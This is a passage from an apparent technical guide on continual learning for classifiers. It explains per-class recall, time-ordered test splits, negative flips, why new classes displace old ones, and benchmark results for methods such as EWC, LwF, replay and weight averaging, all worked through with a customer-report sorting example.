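**Recall for each class.** A class's recall is the share of its test examples that the model labels correctly. Konaté, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Toward industrial use of continual learning*, argue that quality control in a factory depends on the class with the worst recall, because a model that misses one type of defect lets all of those defects through. They propose reporting the lowest recall among the classes seen so far. They also average these minimums over the sequence to give a single score, which they lower if the minimums vary a lot.

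In one test on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 20 stored images per class, a method called Weight Align had a mean accuracy of 73.4%, against 46.1% for GDumb, which simply trains on the stored images. But GDumb did better on worst-class accuracy, with 17.4% against 6.5% for Weight Align. Worst-class accuracy is a harsh and rather noisy measure, especially with many classes and few test examples of each, so it is safer to report the recall for every class than the minimum alone.

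**Dates of the test data.** If a team splits its reports at random, the test set may contain dozens of reports about an outage that also appears in the training data. The model then scores higher than it will on next month's reports. A time-ordered split avoids this by testing only on reports from after the training period. Tuning must also use only reports from before the cut-off.

In *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*, Peleška and Šír (2026) extend this to a series of updates. They train on all data up to a certain date, test on the next period, then add that period to the training data and repeat. Across 12 prediction tasks on four databases, models trained on older data generally did worse on a later test period.

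They also propose a score that gives the near future more weight. If Sᵢ is the set of examples in the i-th period after training, each example in that period has the weight

(1 − α)ⁱ⁻¹ / Σⱼ |Sⱼ| (1 − α)ʲ⁻¹.

With α = 0 every example counts equally, while with α = 0.3 an example from the second period counts 70% as much as one from the first. A score that discounts later periods suits a team that updates its model often, because the team will replace the model before the distant periods arrive. In the experiments, changing α changed which training method scored best on only one of the five regression tasks.

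The company still needs the older test set alongside a time-ordered test, because last month's reports may contain few examples of a rare old problem. Testing on both recent and older reports lets it judge whether the update is useful and whether it has made the model worse at older problems.

### Regressions

Even with all these figures, a team may miss errors that users notice immediately. A regression is an input that the old model classified correctly and the updated model gets wrong. Researchers also call it a negative flip. An update can have four outcomes for any test example: both versions are right, both are wrong, the new version corrects an error (a positive flip), or it introduces one. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate over N test examples as

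NFR = (1/N) × (number of examples with old prediction = correct label and new prediction ≠ correct label).

The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. A gain of two points could therefore mean that an update corrected 2% of predictions and broke none, or that it corrected 12% and broke 10%. Forgetting and backward transfer also compare averages, so they can't distinguish these cases either.

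Yan and colleagues found that two copies of the same network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences were evenly split between new errors and corrections, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the images with no change in accuracy. When they replaced a small network with a larger one, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, but the larger network made new errors on 4.89% of the images while correcting about 9.3%.

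Yan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of new data. Doubling the number of training examples per class produced negative flips on 3.98% of the test images, while doubling the number of classes from 500 to 1,000 produced them on 8.05% of the test images from the original 500 classes. In both cases they trained the new model on all the data, so missing old examples can't explain the flips. Joint training therefore doesn't prevent regressions, and new classes seem to cause more of them than new examples do.

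The regression rate depends on what is in the test set. A stolen-account report can't become a regression in autumn, because the old sorter could not have got it right. If such reports make up half the test set, they halve the rate without preventing any new errors. The team should calculate the rate on the three original classes alone, and list the regressions by class to see which are serious. A billing complaint that now goes to the faults team is delayed by a day, while an abuse report that goes there may leave someone exposed to further harm.

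*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now use negative flips to compare versions of language models as well as classifiers.

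## Why new classes displace old ones

If the company trains its sorter only on reports of stolen accounts, the sorter will soon label almost every report "stolen account", including billing complaints that it used to sort correctly. The spring update, run the same way, does much less damage. The difference has two causes. Training on a batch of only a new class lowers the scores of every other class. The model also learns no boundary between classes that never appear together in training, even when the old classes don't change.

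### How a batch moves the outputs

The last layer computes the score of class k as zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ. Here h is the list of features, wₖ is a list of weights, and bₖ, the bias, is a single number that the layer adds to the class's score on every input. For an example whose correct class is y, the loss is

−log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Raising zₖ slightly raises the second term by pₖ times as much. It lowers the first term only if k is the correct class. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss grows as the score grows, is therefore pₖ − 1 for the correct class and pₖ for every other class. The bias adds directly to the score, so it has the same gradient. Averaged over a batch, this gives

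gradient on bₖ = (mean predicted probability of class k) − (share of class k in the batch).

Training moves each bias in the opposite direction to its gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. A bias rises when the model gives its class less probability than the class's share of the batch, and falls when the model gives it more.

Suppose the autumn batch contains only stolen accounts, and the model gives every report in it the same probabilities:

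| | Billing | Faults | Abuse | Stolen accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted probability | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of the batch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gradient on the bias | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Change in the bias at learning rate 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.45 |

Suppose a billing complaint scores 2 for billing, 1 for faults, 0 for abuse and 1 for stolen accounts. The model gives billing 53% and stolen accounts 20%. After one training step, the billing score is 1.80 and the stolen-account score is 1.45. After a second step on the same batch, which contains no billing complaints, the scores are 1.62 and 1.87, and the model classifies the complaint as a stolen account. This example counts only the changes to the biases, and real learning rates are usually much smaller, so the same shift would take more steps. But every step moves the scores in the same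 direction. None of the new reports belong to an old class, so the gradient for each old class stays positive until the model gives that class no probability on those reports.

Suppose a spring batch contains all three known classes, with 50% of its reports about billing, 30% about faults and 20% about abuse, while the model's mean probabilities are 46%, 36% and 18%. The gradients are −0.04, +0.06 and −0.02, so the biases change by +0.02, −0.03 and +0.01. These steps are small and self-correcting. If the bias for faults falls too far, the mean probability of faults drops below 30% and the next step raises the bias again.

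The weights wₖ follow the same rule, except that each example's error is multiplied by its features. Training on a batch of stolen-account reports therefore lowers the old classes' scores most for inputs that resemble those reports. For example, the billing score falls more for a complaint about a strange charge than for one about a late invoice.

Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020) argue in *SS-IL* that this gradient causes class-incremental models to favour recent classes. They found this bias even in a model that used both replay and distillation. The model learned ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in ten groups of 100 classes, and could store 10,000 old images. By the last group, it could keep only about 11 images for each of the 900 old classes, and its predictions for images from those classes were still heavily skewed towards the newest group.

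A little replay isn't enough because the biases settle when each class's mean predicted probability equals its share of the training data. If a batch has 90 stolen accounts and 10 replayed reports, the model learns to give stolen accounts an average probability of 90%.

Distillation can pass on a bias toward recent classes. When Ahn and colleagues gave the old model images of new classes, it assigned the great majority of them to the most recent group of classes it had been trained on. An updated model trained to match those outputs acquires the same bias.

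Their remedy is to compute one softmax over the old classes and another over the new ones, so that a new example produces no gradient on the old outputs. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists this among current remedies, along with a softmax restricted to the classes in the batch. Neither remedy would help the company if it trained on stolen accounts alone, because a softmax over a single class always gives 100%, so the loss is zero and the model learns nothing. A more general drawback of separate softmaxes is that no part of the classification loss compares an old class with a new one.

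### Classes that never meet in training

Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning: survey and performance evaluation on image classification*, distinguish the bias towards recent classes from what they call inter-task confusion, the failure to separate classes learned at different times. Some of their baseline tests help to show how much each matters. They taught a network the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 ten at a time. It scored 80.7% on the first ten classes, and then its final accuracy on all 100 depended on how they continued:

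| What happened after the first ten classes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.9% |
| Fine-tuning, but with the old classes' output weights left alone | 10.1% |
| The same, with the features frozen as well | 14.4% |
| Fine-tuning with 2,000 stored images | 37.9% |

Protecting the old output weights raised accuracy by only about two points. In the third row, everything that produces an old class's score stayed fixed once the model had learned that class, yet accuracy still collapsed. Part of the drop must come from using features learned on ten classes to recognise 90 others, but preserving the old scores clearly did not make them comparable with the new ones.

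Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, explain why. For an old input x of class i, the model has to satisfy

wᵢ·h(x) > wⱼ·h(x)

for every new class j. While the model trains on the old data, wⱼ does not exist yet. While it trains on the new data, x is no longer available. Training therefore never checks the inequality, which holds only by luck. The argument covers methods that do no more than protect old weights. Replay escapes it by bringing x back.

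They illustrate this with points in a plane and no biases. The first increment contains one point each of classes 0 and 1, and the model learns the weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The second contains one point each of classes 2 and 3, and the model learns (1, 2) and (−1, 3) while the old weights stay fixed. The final scores are:

| Point and correct class | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
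| (−1, 1), class 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1), class 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2), class 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2), class 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The classifier gets every point right when it chooses only between the two classes in that point's pair, but gets every point wrong when it chooses among all four. Lesort and colleagues discuss only the first row, where the old point is assigned to class 3, but the two new points are also assigned to old classes. A missing boundary can cause the classifier to mistake old classes for new ones or new classes for old ones, whereas the push on the biases always favours the new class.

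The features a model learns can also contribute to the problem. Lesort and colleagues imagine a model that first learns to tell white cats from black cats, and then white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough for both increments, so training doesn't require the model to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Better features wouldn't fully solve the problem. Even if all four kinds of animal were easy to separate, the model would have learned one line between the two kinds of cat and another between the two kinds of dog, and neither line has to separate cats from dogs.

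Maltoni and Lomonaco trained networks on six successive batches of photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compared models that were given the batch each test image belonged to with models that were not. For every method tested both ways, average accuracy was more than 30 percentage points higher with this information.

### Splitting the loss in two

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, put the difficulty into a formula. Call the classes that arrive together a group. If an input belongs to class j of group k, then

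P(class j of group k) = P(class j, given group k) × P(group k).

Suppose the sorter sees a billing complaint after the autumn update. It gives 60% to the original group of billing, faults and abuse, and 90% to billing within that group. The probability of the right answer is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the product becomes a sum:

−log 0.54 = −log 0.9 − log 0.6, or 0.62 = 0.11 + 0.51.

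Most of this loss comes from the choice of group. For a report about a stolen account, all of it comes from that choice, because the newer group has only one class to choose from.

The formula assumes that no input belongs to two classes in the same group and that no input belongs to two groups. A report from someone whose account was stolen and then used to run up a bill would violate the second assumption, unless the company's labelling rules give such reports a single label. Classes can return in later increments, because Kim and colleagues keep such a class in its original group and treat the later examples as more data for it.

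Their first theorem uses the sum to bound the class-incremental loss. If the loss within the group is at most ε and the loss on the choice of group is at most δ, the class-incremental loss is at most ε + δ. They also prove a converse, that if the total loss is at most η, each part is at most η. This holds because neither factor in the product can exceed 1, so a high product requires both factors to be high.

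Choosing the group is closely related to out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an input is unlike anything in a given body of training data. Imagine one detector per group, each giving the probability that an input belongs to its own group. Kim and colleagues prove that a good choice of group yields good detectors, and that good detectors yield a good choice of group. To get from detectors to groups, they divide each detector's probability by the sum over all detectors. If detector k has a loss of at most δₖ and the input belongs to group g, the loss on the choice of group is at most

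exp(δ_g) × Σₖ (1 − exp(−δₖ)).

The sum gains a term with every group, so the guarantee weakens as groups accumulate. Suppose the right detector gives 90% and every other detector gives 10%. After the first update there are two groups, and the right detector's share of the sum is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. After the ninth there are ten groups, and its share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 50%, so detectors that seemed good enough at first may no longer be.

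Kim and colleagues built on this result by combining a task-incremental learner with a detector for each group. Their methods beat strong baselines by a large margin. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that an ordinary detector is not the best tool for choosing between groups because it ignores information a class-incremental learner has, such as replayed examples and what the model has learned about the other groups.

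The theorems describe a finished model, regardless of how the team trained it. They show which part of the loss is large, but not whether the cause is the push on the outputs or a missing boundary.

### What shared labels change

In the spring update, the groups are the two countries, and both use the same three labels. A report counts as correctly sorted if the model answers "billing", whichever country it thinks the report came from. *Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2023) writes the probability for this setting as a sum over groups:

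P(billing) = Σₖ P(billing, given country k) × P(country k).

The group's probability is now a weight in an average. Suppose the model would give "billing" 90% if the report came from the old country and 84% if it came from the new one. If it gives each country a 50% probability, "billing" gets 87%. Even if it gives the wrong country 100%, the probability of "billing" stays between 84% and 90%. In the autumn update, a 50% probability for the right group would have halved the probability of the right answer.

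The country still matters when the two predictions disagree. If the same words usually mean a billing problem in one country and a technical fault in the other, the probability of a billing problem might be 90% in the first and 20% in the second, and choosing the wrong country would change the label. So fixed classes do not always make an update safe, but they remove the separate penalty for choosing the wrong group. Task-incremental learning also avoids this penalty, because the model is given the group, so the group's probability is always 1.

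### Testing this on digits and photographs

If this account is right, methods that only protect old knowledge should do much worse when classes are new, while methods that bring back old examples should still do well. An experiment by Van de Ven and colleagues can test this because they trained similar networks on the same images under each setting.

Besides Split MNIST, they used Split CIFAR-100, which presents 100 classes of photographs in ten groups of ten. With fixed labels, every group of photographs shared the same ten outputs, just as every pair of digits shared two, while with new classes, each class had its own output. They repeated the digit tests 20 times and the photograph tests ten times, dividing the classes differently each time.

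Three of the methods they compared are especially useful here. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a form of parameter regularisation. Learning without forgetting (LwF) is a form of distillation that uses only the new images. The replay method stored 100 images per class. Average final accuracy was:

| Method | Digits, fixed labels | Digits, new classes | Photographs, fixed labels | Photographs, new classes |
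|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.1% | 19.9% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 63.0% | 20.6% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| LwF | 71.2% | 21.9% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Replay | 93.8% | 88.8% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Joint training | 98.6% | 98.2% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

These columns are not directly comparable. On the digits, guessing scores 50% with fixed labels but 10% with new classes. On the photographs, the fixed-label task is artificial because each output stands for ten unrelated classes, one from each group. Joint training does slightly worse on it than on naming all 100 classes.

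A fairer measure is the share of the gap between plain fine-tuning and joint training that a method recovers:

(method − fine-tuning) / (joint training − fine-tuning).

| Method | Digits, fixed labels | Digits, new classes | Photographs, fixed labels | Photographs, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 8% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| LwF | 29% | 3% | 39% | 42% |
| Replay | 87% | 88% | 72% | 71% |

Replay recovers almost exactly the same share of the gap to joint training in both settings, while EWC recovers almost nothing when the classes are new. Class-incremental learning is therefore harder, but how much harder depends on the method. It is far harder for a method like EWC, which protects old weights without comparing old classes with new ones. With replay, the remaining gap is still wider in class-incremental learning, at 9.4 percentage points against 4.8 for the digits and 12.2 against 7.9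 for the photographs, but it is wider roughly in proportion to the original gap.

The way van de Ven and colleagues weighted replay probably helped keep new classes from displacing old ones. After N groups of classes, the new data count for 1/N of the loss and the replayed data for the rest. With five pairs of digits, the newest pair counts for a fifth of the loss, which is also its share of the classes. Training then doesn't push old outputs below new ones, unlike in the ImageNet test by Ahn and colleagues, where new images greatly outnumbered the stored ones.

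The failures also look like what the gradient would produce. Plain fine-tuning scored 19.9% on the digits, about what a model would score if it recognised only the last pair. It scored 7.7% on the photographs, which is what a model would score if it correctly classified 77% of the images from the last ten classes and none of the others.

EWC preserved much of what the networks had learned. When the model was given the group each image came from, EWC reached 99.1% on the digits and 76.3% on the photographs, close to joint training's 99.7% and 78.8%. Without that information, it reached 8.2% on the photographs. A rough calculation, which assumes that accuracies multiply as probabilities do, suggests that it chose the right group about 11% of the time, roughly what it would get by always choosing the newest of the ten groups. In the version where the group was given, each group had its own output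 layer, so training on one group did not push down the outputs of another.

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a model may need either replay, which lets it compare old and new classes during training, or a separate template for each class, which lets it compare them when it classifies an input. One template method supports this idea well. It trained a separate generative model for each class, using only that class's images, and assigned each test image to the class whose model fitted it best. It stored no old images, and it had no shared outputs through which new classes could lower the scores of old ones. It reached 93.8% on the digits and 46.8% on the photographs, recovering 94% and 93% of the gap, although it used more network weights than plain fine-tuning.

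LwF's result on the photographs doesn't fit the simple account. The method stores no old images, yet it recovered slightly more of the gap with new classes than with fixed labels. Part of the reason is that van de Ven and colleagues gave distillation less weight than in an earlier study, which substantially improved LwF's score on the photographs.

The gradient suggests another reason. In the version of LwF that Maltoni and Lomonaco describe, distillation has a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the gradient on an old class's score becomes

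pₖ − λqₖ,

where qₖ is the probability that the old model gives class k on the same image. The old class now has a kind of share in the batch, even though the batch contains none of its images. If a photograph of a new class partly resembles an old class, it may also carry some information about the boundary between them. New digits may be less useful stand-ins for old ones, but van de Ven and colleagues did not test this explanation. A team shouldn't conclude from the digits alone that distillation is useless for new classes.

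### The same objects in two orders

CORe50 allows a more direct comparison, because its New Instances and New Classes protocols share their footage and test images, and joint training reaches almost the same accuracy in both. CORe50's *Leaderboard* gives these results after the last batch, for a network that had already learned from ImageNet:

| Method | New Instances | New Classes |
|---|---|---|
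| Plain fine-tuning | 54.69% | 10.75% |
| EWC | 57.40% | 26.22% |
| LwF | 59.42% | 27.60% |
| Joint training | 65.15% | 64.65% |

With new instances, fine-tuning ends about 10 points below joint training. Lomonaco and Maltoni call this gap "quite modest" and attribute its small size to careful tuning and to every batch refreshing the model's memory of all the objects. It is still a real loss, and fine-tuning's accuracy also varied with the order of the batches, with a standard deviation of about six points over ten random orders. With new classes, the gap grows to 54 points. The last batch contains five of the 50 objects, so a model that recognised only those would score at most 10%, and fine-tuning scored barely more.

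The EWC and LwF figures are early results that the benchmark's makers had not published elsewhere. They are less discouraging than the digit results. EWC recovered 26% of the gap with new instances and 29% with new classes, so protecting weights can help when classes are new. Maltoni and Lomonaco advise stopping training early on each new batch when using such methods, which would also limit how far the old outputs fall. EWC still reached only 26% accuracy, compared with 65% for joint training.

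Training pushes a class's output up or down depending on whether the class is in the batch, regardless of whether the class is new. In CORe50's first mixed protocol, most batches contained five objects that the model already knew, and the other 45 were missing. Plain fine-tuning ended at 19.39% accuracy under this protocol, compared with 64.13% for joint training.

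## When new examples of known classes defeat an update

The spring update adds no classes to the report sorter, and in this setting on CORe50, plain fine-tuning ended only about ten points below joint training. But an update is meant to improve the released model, and it can fail to do so even if the model forgets very little.

Nie and colleagues built their benchmark around the aim of updating a model without any old data and coming close to what joint training would achieve. The released model has learned from a large base dataset, and each increment is only a tenth of that size. Lomonaco and Maltoni had reported that fine-tuning with early stopping on each batch controlled forgetting well. Nie and colleagues found that early stopping can fail when the increments are much smaller than the base data.

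### Ten small updates

Nie and colleagues used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Half of each dataset's training images served as base data, and the other half formed ten increments. For CIFAR-100, that meant 25,000 base images and about 2,500 in each increment. Every method trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and the results are averages over five runs with the increments in different orders. Most methods started from a released model that scored 64.34% on CIFAR-100 or 71.54% on ImageNet-100. After ten updates, test accuracy had changed by this many points:

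| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | +7.10 | +6.70 |
| Method of Nie and colleagues | +4.93 | +2.33 |
| LwF | +2.83 | −1.79 |
| Plain fine-tuning | +0.19 | −2.80 |
| DER | −2.70 | −3.10 |
| iCaRL | −4.59 | +0.10 |

On CIFAR-100, the gain from fine-tuning was smaller than its margin of error. On ImageNet-100, fine-tuning on almost 65,000 new labelled images made the model worse. But those images contained useful information, since joint training gained 6.7 points from them.

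The comparison probably favors the new method somewhat. Nie and colleagues adapted the other methods with as few changes as possible, and they ran fine-tuning for only ten epochs (passes through the data), compared with 60 for their own method. Better tuning might raise some of the weaker scores.

### Why preserving old answers is not enough

In class-incremental learning, a method can do well just by limiting how much accuracy it loses on old classes, because accuracy on the new classes starts at zero and can only rise. When the classes are fixed, the model can already predict all of them, so accuracy can rise only if the update corrects existing errors.

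Distillation can interfere with those corrections. Suppose a customer in the new country complains about a bill and the released sorter classifies the report as "faults". Training on the correct label teaches the model to change its answer, while distillation on the same report trains it to keep the old one. The conflict is strongest on the reports where the old answer most needs correcting. Parameter regularisation has a similar drawback, since the weights it protects may be the ones that need to change.

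Replay avoids this conflict, but Nie and colleagues gave the replay methods only 20 stored images per class. Such images tend to be typical of their class, and the model mostly gets them right already, so they help more with preserving knowledge than with difficult cases. A network trained repeatedly on the same few images can also overfit to them, which Nie and colleagues blame for much of the failure. iCaRL's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 base data fell by 33 points, compared with nine for plain fine-tuning. Replay might have done better with a larger memory.

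### Blended labels, noise and slow averaging

Nie and colleagues use two copies of the released model, a student and a teacher. The student trains on the new increment, while the teacher changes slowly and becomes the next released version.

**Blended labels.** For each new example, the student's target is halfway between the correct label and the teacher's prediction. If y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p is the teacher's probability, the target for class k is

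qₖ = (yₖ + pₖ) / 2.

The published formula also includes a temperature, but it cancels out. For the misread billing complaint, the target might be:

| | Billing | Faults | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher's prediction | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Blended target | 65% | 30% | 5% |

The correct class always gets at least half of the target probability, so the student still learns to correct the mistake. But the gradient on each score starts at half its usual size, and the student can stop at 65% instead of continuing towards 100%. The target also still reflects this complaint's resemblance to a technical fault. If the teacher is right, with 80% on billing, the target rises to 90%, which moves the example a little further from the boundary.

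In a CIFAR-100 test, a student model trained on ordinary labels lost 0.88 points over the ten updates, while one trained on blended labels gained 4.09.

Blended labels preserve the old boundary only near the new examples. To preserve other parts of it, Nie and colleagues add strong random noise to the new images until many no longer clearly belong to their original class. The teacher's predictions on these noisy images help reveal where the old boundary lies, and the student learns to copy them regardless of the original labels.

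The benefit of strong noise seems small. After one increment, the student scored 65.30% with the best noise level and 64.89% with a hundredth of that level. Noise five times stronger than the best level lowered accuracy to 62.34%, below the released model's accuracy. The experiments covered only images, and a text classifier would need another way to create borderline inputs, such as deleting words.

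**Slow averaging.** After ten epochs, and then every five epochs, the method moves the teacher's weights a little towards the student's:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student.

With the published settings, α, the weight given to the previous average, falls from about 0.97 to 0.89 during an increment. Multiplying the successive values shows that about half of the final average still comes from the version before the update. Averaging after every training step didn't work because the teacher quickly became almost the same as the student and forgot what the student had forgotten.

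Nie and colleagues also offer a proof that the averaged model should have a low loss on both old and new data. The proof rescales the slopes of the loss at the old weights and at the student's weights, and treats the results as the slope at the average. That step is not valid in general, because the average of two sets of weights with low loss can have a high loss. The case for averaging therefore rests on experiments.

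Other experiments support averaging weights. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) trained networks on one part of a dataset after another and averaged the weights saved after each part. With the smallest parts they tried, this raised accuracy by 8.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.7 on Tiny ImageNet. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model learned from a teacher's token-by-token predictions, and the best results came from a teacher whose weights were a slow moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher was stable but limited what the student could learn, and using the student as its own teacher made training diverge.

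The full method achieved 69% of joint training's gain on CIFAR-100 but only 35% on ImageNet-100. When Nie and colleagues divided the new CIFAR-100 data into 20 increments instead of five, the method's gain stayed near five points, but accuracy on the base data went from a gain of 0.61 points to a loss of 2.35. They still recommend occasional full retraining because errors can build up over a long series of increments. Teams that have deleted their old data have the most use for the method, but they can't follow that advice.

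### Increments without drift

Nie and colleagues present their method as an answer to changing inputs, but their CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 tests drew the base data and the increments at random from the same pool of images. Every class appears in every increment, and nothing about the images changes over time. The number of examples per class does vary, ranging from 12 to 40 in the most uneven CIFAR-100 increment.

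The results therefore say little about drift. What they do show is that an update can fail without any. Lee and Storkey studied this effect separately by splitting datasets into parts with the same distribution and the same number of examples per class. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten parts with DER++, a replay method unrelated to DER, and compared three cases:

| How the network saw the data | Final accuracy |
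|---|---|
| All at once | 73.72% |
| Ten similar parts, each with all 100 classes | 63.35% |
| Ten parts with ten new classes each | 53.00% |

About half of the loss in the class-incremental test (47% on Tiny ImageNet) occurred even when every part of the training data contained all the classes. When the parts were alike, plain training did about as well as the continual-learning methods, except that replay helped when a part was so small that the 500 stored examples added a lot to it.

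Lee and Storkey split CIFAR-100 into 50 parts and trained a network on each in turn. The network reached 100% accuracy on each part while training on it, but that accuracy then fell quickly to about the level of its test accuracy. They call this forgetting, though much of it may be the loss of memorised detail, because test accuracy kept rising as the network saw more parts.

Preventing all forgetting might not be enough to match joint training. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split image datasets into four similar parts, trained a network on each part in turn, and kept a frozen copy after each one. They joined the features from all the copies and trained a new output layer on them using the whole dataset. This preserved everything each copy had learned, but the combined features consistently gave lower accuracy than features from a network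 trained at every stage on all the data so far.

Hess and colleagues attribute the difference to "co-observation", the benefit of training on different data together. Suppose billing complaints in the old country usually mention an invoice number, while those in the new country usually name a payment app. A sorter trained on the two countries separately can learn one shortcut for each. Training on both together makes it more likely to learn what the complaints have in common.

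An experiment with handwritten digits tested this idea. A network learned to tell odd from even digits in clean images, and small from large digits in noisy ones. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images, which requires something from both tasks. Joint training did better than the combined frozen copies, even though neither had seen that combination of images and labels while learning its features.

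In the same study, distillation preserved features but didn't restore the benefit of co-observation, while replay restored part of it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the poor replay results of Nie and colleagues, who scored the updated classifier itself. Hess and colleagues measured the quality of the features, using an output layer trained on all the data. Replay could improve the features while a small memory still leaves the classifier overfitted.

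### Increments made of mistakes

Teams that label new data by hand often start with the cases the model got wrong. Nie and colleagues describe this practice when they explain their setting, but they choose their increments at random, so easy and difficult examples appear in the usual proportions. An earlier study suggests that increments made only of mistakes are more dangerous than random ones.

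In *Bi-Objective Continual Learning*, Tao, Hong and colleagues (2020) designed one of the first methods for new instances of known classes. They split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into five sessions and changed the lighting and colour saturation in each later session, so their increments contained drift, though it was artificial. Their method stores a small set of representative images and their features. During an update, it penalises movement of those features, most strongly in the dimensions where similar images vary least. It also draws each new example towards the nearest stored example of its own class and away from those of other classes. After all five sessions, it reached 53.76% on CIFAR-100, compared with 51.24% for the next best method. It wouldn't qualify for Nie and colleagues' benchmark because it keeps old images.

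Tao and colleagues also asked which new examples a device with little computing power should learn from. They chose 1,000 images from each CIFAR-10 session in one of three ways: at random, from those the current model misclassified, or from those with the highest loss. Random choice worked best and the highest-loss images worked worst. With either kind of difficult example, the accuracy of plain fine-tuning dropped sharply in later sessions. Tao and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to noise in such examples, some of which may be hard for anyone to classify.

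For the spring update, the company should therefore label a random sample of the new country's reports as well as those that customers or staff flag as misrouted. Correctly sorted reports are worth labelling too, because they show the model which of its answers to keep.

### New kinds of a known class

Entity-30 is a harder test because it adds new subtypes of known classes. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and later have to classify dalmatians as dogs. CORe50's New Instances batches are easier in this respect because the objects stay the same. For the report sorter, a new subtype would be billing complaints about a payment method that didn't exist when the team gathered the base data.

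Entity-30 has 30 classes with eight subtypes each. In *Balancing Between Forgetting and Acquisition in Incremental Subpopulation Learning*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a model on four subtypes of every class, then added the other 120 subtypes in 4, 8 or 15 steps. Before any update, the model scored 50.18% on the new subtypes. Plain fine-tuning on these subtypes in 15 steps lowered that score to 14.68%. Over all subtypes, old and new, the fine-tuned model scored 13.77%, compared with 87.63% for joint training.

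This collapse may be partly due to classes missing from each step's training data, rather than to the new subtypes alone. Only the four-step version gives every class a new subtype at each step. Each step covers 15 of the 30 classes in the eight-step version, and only eight in the 15-step version. Training on those eight pushes down the outputs for the 22 absent classes, just as a class-incremental update does for old classes.

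A model that recognised only the classes in the last step could score at most 100%, 50% or 27% in the three versions, because every class has the same number of test images. Fine-tuning scored about half of that maximum each time:

| | 4 steps | 8 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in each step | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Highest possible score from those classes alone | 100% | 50% | 27% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.08% | 23.08% | 13.77% |
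| Method of Liang and colleagues | 72.88% | 72.14% | 71.69% |
| Method of Nie and colleagues | 75.68% | 74.89% | 70.25% |
| Joint training | 87.63% | 87.63% | 87.63% |

This pattern suggests that missing classes explain much of the fall from 48% to 14%, but the evidence is inconclusive because the number of updates rises as the number of classes in each step falls. A second dataset, Entity-13, helps a little to separate these two effects. When every step covered all 13 classes, going from five steps to ten lowered the accuracy of fine-tuning from 59.16% to 50.88%. With 13 steps that each left out three classes, accuracy fell further, to 41.72%. More updates therefore lower accuracy even when no classes are missing, but the three extra steps seem unlikely to explain all of the second drop.

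Liang and colleagues report more direct evidence in their supplement. They trained on a new subtype of just one class in Living-17, a related dataset of 17 classes. With the usual loss, the output weights of the other 16 classes changed about four times as much as with a loss that concentrates on difficult examples, and accuracy on the old subtypes fell more than 12 points further.

New subtypes are harmful even when no class is missing. In the four-step version of Entity-30, fine-tuning ended almost 40 points below joint training. On Living-17, fine-tuning ended at 42.53% after two updates that each gave every class a new subtype, compared with 94.32% for joint training. So the 13.77% figure seems to combine two problems of roughly similar size, only one of which comes from the new subtypes.

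Both specialised methods held up much better. Liang and colleagues freeze the features after the base training and learn a new output layer at each step. They then add a multiple of the new layer's weights to the old layer's, choosing the multiple to balance accuracy on new examples against an estimate of forgetting. This method did slightly better than Nie and colleagues' method with 15 steps and slightly worse with four or eight.

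An update with missing classes still counts as instance-incremental. *Automatic Construction of Pattern Classifiers Capable of Continuous Incremental Learning and Unlearning* (2025) explicitly allows each batch to contain data for "all or partial classes". The company can check for missing classes before training by counting the labels in its spring batch. A batch with only billing complaints, for example, could make the model worse at recognizing faults and abuse.

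## Choosing an update method

The choice of update method depends mostly on which classes appear in the new batch and what the team may keep from earlier data. The team may be allowed to keep every example, a small sample, some statistics about each class, or only the old model.

### Joint retraining

A team can add the new increment to its stored data, correct any outdated labels, and train on all of it. This method suits both instance-incremental and class-incremental learning because every training batch can contain every class. A team should consider it first and look for a method that needs fewer resources only if something rules it out.

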